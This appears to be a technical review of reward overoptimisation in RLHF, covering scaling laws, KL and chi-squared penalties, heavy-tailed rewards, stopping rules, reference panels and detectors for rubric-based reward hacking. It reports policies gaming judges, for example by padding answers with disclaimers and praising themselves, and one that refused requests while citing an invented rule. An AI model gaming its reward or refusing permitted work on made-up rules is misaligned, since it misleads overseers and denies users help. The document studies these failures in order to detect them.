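Gao and colleagues needed far more quality measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

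best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α mainly reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how much the proxy's errors later reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats) well. Kim and colleagues later based their measure γ on the same curve.

The curves also show how much of the possible gain developers lose by stopping too early or too late. The table gives the share of the peak gain that remains at different KL divergences, calculated from the two formulas. The percentages don't depend on α or β.

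| KL divergence | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence does less harm than continuing to twice the ideal, so it makes sense to stop early when in doubt.

A KL limit that suits best-of-n may not suit reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, presumably because many of PPO's changes were unrelated to the reward. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

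Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy converge earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that dividing a run into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward if α and β stayed the same, but they didn't test this.

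### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

More comparisons led to higher gold rewards in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

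√min(log M, K)

If K is smaller than log M, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use everything in the data. If K is larger, the policy has already used everything in the data, and further optimisation can only exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The theory imagines a large stock of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how much comparisons made for some prompts help with others. The exact upper bound is

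gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two halves. One shows that a policy can't gain more than its KL budget allows:

1. The starting policy chooses answers without regard to quality, so the quality of its answer is a random draw from the normal distribution.
2. A standard inequality covers any move of K nats from one distribution to another. The new average of a quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f).
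3. Let f be t × (quality − average quality), where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The value of t that makes this smallest is √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K).

The other half shows that a policy can't gain more than the comparisons allow:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt.
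2. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average.
3. At best, then, the policy finds the best of about 2pM random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), which gives the limit. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing none of the compared answers.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks them all, guarantees a gain of the same general form. This gain has a smaller constant and log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Similar guarantees hold when the labels are noisy.

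### Testing the formula

A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labelled answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any value of n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) had an r² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The r² was 0.989 and 0.972 for the larger proxies, and somewhat lower when the labels were noisy. But a curve based on log M, without the square root, fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when its labels were noisy. The experiment gives strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Because the constant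 a can shift the whole curve up or down, a good fit is evidence for the curve's shape but not for the size of the gain.

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts.

### What the formula implies for a KL budget

If we ignore p, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, so 500 times as much data raises the upper bound by about 40%. The percentage depends on p, though. With an invented value of p = 0.01, the exact upper bound rises by 84%, because only about 12 of the answers in the smaller dataset would be relevant to a new prompt.

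Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the budget is log 3,000, or about 8 nats, which is roughly equivalent to best-of-8,000 sampling. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. Doubling the maximum gain would require four times the budget, and therefore about 8 quadrillion comparisons. Developers would do better to improve the scorer in some other way than to collect that many.

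The budget depends on p, which nobody can observe directly. It would be 5.7 nats (about best-of-800) if p were 0.001, and 10.3 nats (about best-of-80,000) if p were 0.1. The theory's guarantee is also much weaker than its upper bound here. With p = 0.01, log(p√(2M)) is only about 2 nats, so the proof leaves a wide range between the optimisation that the data can certainly support and the point beyond which it can't help. The experiment stopped at 8 nats, so it doesn't show what happens beyond that budget.

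The gold reward was a model, so the results don't account for any difference between its scores and people's preferences. The researchers also didn't train a policy. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers. The reweighting approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but real training can increase KL divergence through changes that don't affect the reward, and it can find answers that 8,192 samples would miss. The formula is most useful as a warning to developers who plan to optimise hard against a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons.

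### Why a KL limit may not protect the policy

A KL limit can fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t rises.

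Suppose a policy mostly answers as before but gives one kind of very high-scoring answer more often. The table compares two invented score distributions. The chance of a score above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed distribution and exp(−t) in the light-tailed one.

| Distribution | Answers made more common | Starting probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
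| Heavy-tailed | Scores above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 nats |
| Heavy-tailed | Scores above 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 20 | 0.001 nats |
| Light-tailed | Scores above 1,000 | exp(−1,000) | 1% | 10 | 9.9 nats |

When scores have heavy tails, the policy can achieve the same rise in average score at a lower KL divergence by using rarer answers with more extreme scores. If those scores are mistaken, true quality barely changes, and neither the average score nor the KL divergence would show the problem.

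Existing reward models don't seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them using random text and ordinary model answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger one, Starling-7B, would score too highly. Producing the best of these texts in 1% of answers would take 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. They couldn't search every possible text, and a future reward model could have heavier tails.

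If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, harder optimisation should keep improving the answers, yet Gao and colleagues saw them get worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. This dependence seems the more pressing problem for current reward models, and a KL limit doesn't solve it either.

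Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. When they trained with a KL penalty on these scores, a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher gold reward. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which are more severe for large increases in an answer's probability, worked better. Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would have chosen the same answers with either set of scores. Testing a scorer with best-of-n therefore can't rule out this kind of failure in reinforcement learning.

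Developers should also check whether their software reports KL divergence per token or over the whole answer. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 4 nats over a 400-token answer.

### Penalising rare answers more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Both use the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers, while χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the first row of the table above, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats but the χ² divergence is about 100.

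Their argument starts from a definition. A proxy is reasonable if its scores correlate with true quality on the starting policy's answers, and reward hacking occurs if optimising it produces a policy that is worse than the starting one. If the correlation is r, and each gain is in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores or quality, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

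In the three-answer example, r is 0.81. At λ = 0.05, the χ² divergence is 2.0, and the bound guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.046; it rises by 0.050. At λ = 0.02, the χ² divergence is 30, and the bound guarantees only that true quality falls by no more than 0.26; it falls by 0.24. Between the two settings, the χ² divergence grows 15-fold and the KL only fourfold, so a χ² penalty would have discouraged the harmful change more strongly.

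The bound is usually cautious. For best-of-n, the χ² divergence is roughly n/2. With normally distributed scores and the same correlation of 0.81, the bound guarantees an improvement at n = 16 but not at n = 32, though quality may well keep rising.

Developers also have to estimate r, and a small sample can make the estimate too high. If they drew 50 answers from the starting policy in the example, there would be a 36% chance that none was the poor but appealing one. The other two answers alone give an r of 1, so the formula would then call for no penalty.

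Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties when training a language model, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the five KL runs (0.27), so the experiment shows that some penalty is essential but not that χ² is better. They also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, whereas developers would have to use an independent check.

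For models that take many actions in a row, the researchers recommend comparing the situations each policy reaches as well as its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the starting policy but left patients with dangerously abnormal glucose levels.

### When to stop

For best-of-n, developers can directly measure where to limit n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take a pool of answers whose quality is known and sort the answers to each prompt by score. They then find the average quality at each rank and calculate the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool. Suppose a pool has four answers with qualities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, from the lowest score to the highest. The expected quality is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.52 for n = 2, 0.48 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n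 = 4, so the limit should be 2.

The rule is to stop at the first n where another sample brings no gain. This is the best choice as long as quality rises with rank and then falls at most once. Gui and colleagues choose the limit on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. They warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the size of the pool. A flaw that affects only the top 0.01% of answers will barely show until n is around 10,000.

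They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Correctness with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Three others did worse than a random choice at any n above 1, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model that failed to improve a policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment. Limiting n in the six cases raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32.

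Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as this method at predicting where a limit would help, but it doesn't give developers a value for the limit. A hedged version of best-of-n, which favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one, did about as well as a limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a similar method.

Reinforcement learning produces answers that a fixed pool doesn't contain, so developers have to measure quality during the run. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking produced a better policy, as judged by GPT-4, than using a KL penalty. In simulations, *EvalStop* (2026) stopped runs based on separate evaluation scores. Of the runs it stopped, 98% involved reward hacking, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping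 every run at a fixed point, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. Nobody has yet tested EvalStop on real training runs.

Developers could save checkpoints at regular intervals of KL divergence, measure each one with an independent check on the same prompts, and stop when two in a row fall below the best one by more than twice the standard error of the difference. With 500 prompts, if 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, that threshold is 2.8 percentage points. A single lower result isn't enough reason to stop, because true quality hardly changes between checkpoints near the peak, so chance alone would make about half of the results lower than the one before. After stopping, developers should return to the best checkpoint, or to a slightly earlier one if the results are too close to separate, and measure its quality again on new prompts,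 since the highest of several noisy results is probably too high.

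## Checking progress with judges that gave no reward

For open-ended answers, a reference panel can serve as the independent check by grading the same answers as the training judge without ever supplying reward. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the panel's level off or fall, the policy is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers.

The most detailed test of this procedure comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI. They used a panel to look for judges that credit answers with things the answers don't contain. They also found a problem that better judges didn't fix, because it lay in the rubrics.

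### The training judges and the panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

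The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, it graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts. It used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in the scores had to come from the judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all these judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on criteria the experts marked as met and on those they marked as not met. A perfect score is 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so they agreed with the experts roughly as much as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

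The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it was as good as the panel on this test, and we can't assume the panel is right when the two disagree. Also, the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which may differ quite a bit from what a policy writes after hundreds of training steps.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward usually mixes real improvement with exploitation. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. They then ask how many of these new credits the whole panel rejects:

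exploitation rate = weight of new credits that every panel member rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

Here is an invented example with one medical prompt.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| States when to seek urgent care, and why | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
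| Lists three side effects | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the urgent-care criterion, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. Under a majority vote, the side-effects criterion would count too, raising the rate to 58%. The plain-language criterion doesn't count under either rule, because the judge was already crediting it.

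The next table gives the results of the four runs. The middle columns describe each judge before training, on the untrained model's answers.

| Run | Agreement with panel's majority | Criteria credited against panel's majority | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
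| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge wrongly credited about a tenth of all medical criteria before training, but by the end about two thirds of its new credits were wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicts how much of the later progress will be false. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate still began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

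The rate can also rise when real progress slows. Suppose that between any two checkpoints the judge gives 40 points of new false credit, while 40 points of old false credit disappear because the answers have changed. If the policy also earns 60 points of sound new credit early in training and 20 points later, the rate rises from 40% to 67%, although total false credit stays the same. In the actual runs with the weak judge, the judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so false credit did build up. Developers should track total false credit as well as the rate.

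The researchers confirmed the pattern on 1,000 HealthBench questions, using GPT-4.1 to grade answers against rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a single outside judge in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B using GPT-4o-mini's grades as the reward, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

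They deliberately ignore the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because a difference in strictness could produce a gap even if nothing were wrong. Constant strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, but a bias that grows as the answers change could. For example, the outside judge might dislike long answers while the policy keeps writing longer ones.

### How the training judges went wrong

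Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation.
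- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. This suggests that some repairs would help with any judge, such as splitting criteria that have several parts and requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets each one. The study didn't try either repair.

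### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
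2. Calculate the log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer, first with the rubric in view and then with the prompt alone.
3. Subtract the first number from the second, and average over all the answers.

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.95 without it, a gap of −0.35. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence, in nats per token, between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap closer to zero means that what the policy writes without the rubric has become more like what it writes with it.

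This only makes sense if the policy writes good answers when it sees the rubric, which it did. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. If training teaches the policy to meet the criteria, the good answers should become more likely without the rubric, which shouldn't happen if the policy only learns tricks that fool the judge.

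In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both improve early in training will correlate anyway, so stronger evidence is that the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, while the training judge's scores peaked at or near the last checkpoint. For the medical policies trained with the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero at the same step as the panel's peak at 7 billion parameters (step 250) and at 14 billion (step 200). At 32 billion, the gap came closest to zero at step 325, and the panel's scores peaked at step 400.

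These three policies would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100 if stopped where the gap indicated, and between 0.45 and 1.81 points if stopped by following the training judge. The gap is therefore a good stopping signal, but stopping late did little harm in these runs, at least as measured by the rubric.

Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result. The gap stopped closing under the weak judges, even though answers grew more under them than under the strong ones.

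### Better judges, worse answers

The self-internalization gap and the panel's rubric-based grades both rely on the rubric being a good measure of answer quality. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had the panel compare answers without the rubric. The answers came from the untrained model and the final checkpoint trained with the strong judge, both responding to 500 medical prompts.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

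| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A more accurate training judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

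The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require errors or unwanted content to be absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

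HealthBench scores had exposed the weak judge, but they did not reveal this problem. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something. The policy trained with the strong judge scored well on it, but when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without the rubrics, it rated the trained model slightly lower overall (4.41 against 4.64).

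The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The judges had instructions to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. But a longer answer will contain more false claims even if each claim is as reliable as before. This is roughly what happened. As the policy met more of the presence criteria for a given prompt, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the share that were false didn't rise. Some of the preference for the untrained model therefore comes from the instructions.

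An independent study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found the same reversal in medicine but not in every domain. It trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, then had two outside judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubrics. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 93.6% of the time. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so the result depended on the judge. In creative writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. A single judge without a rubric is therefore not enough to establish whether a policy has improved.

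### What this implies for rubrics

If rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, one remedy is to also reward them for leaving out what is false or unnecessary. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) split each answer into sentences and check whether each one is both factually correct and necessary. The answer's precision is the share of sentences that pass, and its recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

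For example, a 20-sentence answer might earn 80% of the rubric's weight with only 6 sentences that are correct and necessary. Its precision is 0.3, and with equal weights its reward is 0.44. An 8-sentence answer that earns 70% with 6 such sentences has a precision of 0.75 and a reward of 0.72. To discourage repetition, the sentences that address the same criterion share one point of credit.

This is stronger evidence about the cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, because Ryu and colleagues changed the reward and kept the policy and data the same. GPT-5.4, working without a rubric, judged the trained model better than the untrained one on 10.6% of medical prompts when training used the ordinary rubric reward, and on 68.0% when it used the new reward. On HealthBench, the figure rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-5.4 had the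 same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, and those instructions favour the qualities that the new reward adds. A sentence also counts as "necessary" only if it helps to meet a criterion, so a useful warning that the rubric's author forgot would count against the answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. A policy that gets the main decision wrong can make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a policy trained this way replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

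To address this, the study sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. On physicians' criteria that were not used in training, the model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with the ordinary reward, and 36.8 after training with the grouped criteria, still far below where it started. The judge also gives a single verdict on each group, which encourages the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, crediting an answer for a requirement it only partly meets. It might be safer to have the judge mark each criterion separately and let a program combine the marks.

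### When the panel is wrong too

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because an undeserved credit is left out of the count if even one panel judge accepts it. The choice of judges makes this more likely, since OpenAI developed both training judges and one of the panel judges, GPT-5.4, which may share their blind spots. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this concern, as a judge from the same family as its training judge recorded a smaller loss of quality than an unrelated judge did. But the panel can also be too strict. It agreed with the experts only about as well as the strong training judge did, so some of the credits it unanimously rejected were probably sound. The rates are lower bounds on what this panel would find by majority vote, but not necessarily on what experts would find.

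Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

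The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.7. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel. Some of the errors are debatable because people often disagree about these items, but the judges still tended to make the same ones.

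In the worst case, the policy finds a trick that works on every judge, so no gap appears. This is why reasoning judges seemed to train such good policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The most successful policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and declare the refusal correct. The gold judge, which gave the policy no reward during training, rated these answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have seen the problem.

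Smaller tricks can also raise scores from an outside judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a training judge toward answers that praise themselves. The resulting policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers with a baseline's, it scored higher than the other policy, 10.5 to 8.5, so the outside judge apparently favored self-praise too.

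Developers should also leave out judges related to the policy. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's unlabelled answers to 620 clinical questions. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with or without a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges can also favour other models in their family, and that such favouritism shifts HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this problem because their policy was a Qwen model and their panel had no Qwen models.

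### A held-out judge for questions about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The reward came from simple rules. An outside judge, the much larger model Qwen3-VL-235B, later checked each response for reward hacking, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.

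When the rules checked only whether the policy had refused, the judge flagged hacking in 42.6% of responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy and 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter one. Rules that also compared the response with a reference answer lowered these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. Larger policies and better rewards both helped here, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments a better judge lowered the exploitation rate but a larger policy didn't.

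Yao and colleagues also use a measure related to the exploitation rate. They take the responses that earn more reward than the starting model's response to the same question, and calculate the share that the judge labels as hacking. In several runs this share was higher than the share among all responses, which they take as proof that training creates new failures. It shows that the extra reward went disproportionately to bad responses, but the measure doesn't check whether the starting model's response was already bad. Their rules deduct a little reward for every word, so if both models needlessly refuse and the trained one does so more briefly, its response counts as a "newly rewarded failure". The exploitation rate is stricter here because it counts a criterion only if the training judge previously gave no credit for it.

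The study relies on one judge from the same family as the policy and has no large comparison of that judge's verdicts with human ones. In one experiment on questions about charts, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-235B check during training whether responses matched the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the same model also measured that rate, so the policy may only have learned what this judge accepts.

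## Detecting exploitation during training by altering the outputs

Besides having a reference panel score the same answers, developers can alter the answers and rescore them with the training judge. If an answer's score drops much more when developers turn its bullet points into paragraphs than when they change its substance, the score depended mostly on the bullet points. reWordBench (Wu et al.) uses such changes to test reward models before training. Making the same changes during training could show whether a policy's recent gains come from better answers or better formatting.

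The idea is easiest to see in puzzles with an exact solution. In one from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a model is told which trains are eastbound and has to find the rule that eastbound trains carry a red car. It can also pass the check by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers rename the trains, leave their cars unchanged, and apply the model's solution again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of names fails. In open-ended answers, no alteration separates quality from tricks as cleanly.

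### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply the idea to policies trained against a judge. For each answer they test, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write five versions with the same content and a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. Keep the length within 5% of the original, so that a taste for long answers doesn't look like a taste for formatting.
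2. Write five versions with the same format and altered content, by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information.
3. Discard versions that fail the meaning checks. One model must rate the version's similarity to the original above 0.85, and another must find, with a probability above 0.7, that each text implies the other. Summaries must also keep most of the names and other key entities.
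4. Have the training judge score every version. Δfmt is the original's score minus the average score of the format versions, and Δcnt is the original's score minus the average score of the content versions.
5. Calculate G, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and flag the answer if G is above 0.6.

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

Suppose an answer scores 8.0, and its score averages 7.1 after changes to its format and 7.7 after changes to its content. Δfmt is 0.9, Δcnt is 0.3 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the answer. If the two averages were swapped, G would be 0.25.

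Two other detectors run alongside the stress test. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and raises an alarm when the correlation falls by more than two standard deviations beyond its usual change. The other detects answers that have become more accurate while their reasoning has become less valid. A voting rule combines the results of all three. If the system flags more than 10% of a batch, it lowers the scores of the flagged answers by 20%, varies the judge, or removes the flagged answers from the training data.

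Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and writing long answers with citations. They trained each model on each task with two training methods and two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, for a total of 32 combinations. They sampled answers at ten checkpoints in each combination, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers for signs that the policy was exploiting the judge.

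The paper reports that people also considered 74.2% of the flagged answers gamed (precision) and that the system flagged 78.6% of the gamed answers (recall). In the summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Responding to the alarms raised the human win rate from 52.1% to 60.4% and increased training time by about 2%.

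### Errors in the reported results

The headline precision and recall are too high. The paper calls them overall figures, but they are identical to those for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight rows in the results table. The eight rows average 72.0% for precision and 75.6% for recall, close to the 71.7% and 75.2% that the paper gives as overall figures elsewhere. The difference is small, but the results for different thresholds are also inconsistent. The paper reports that recall rises from 75.2% to 78.6% when the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.6. This can't happen on the same data, because a looser threshold flags every answer that a stricter one flags.

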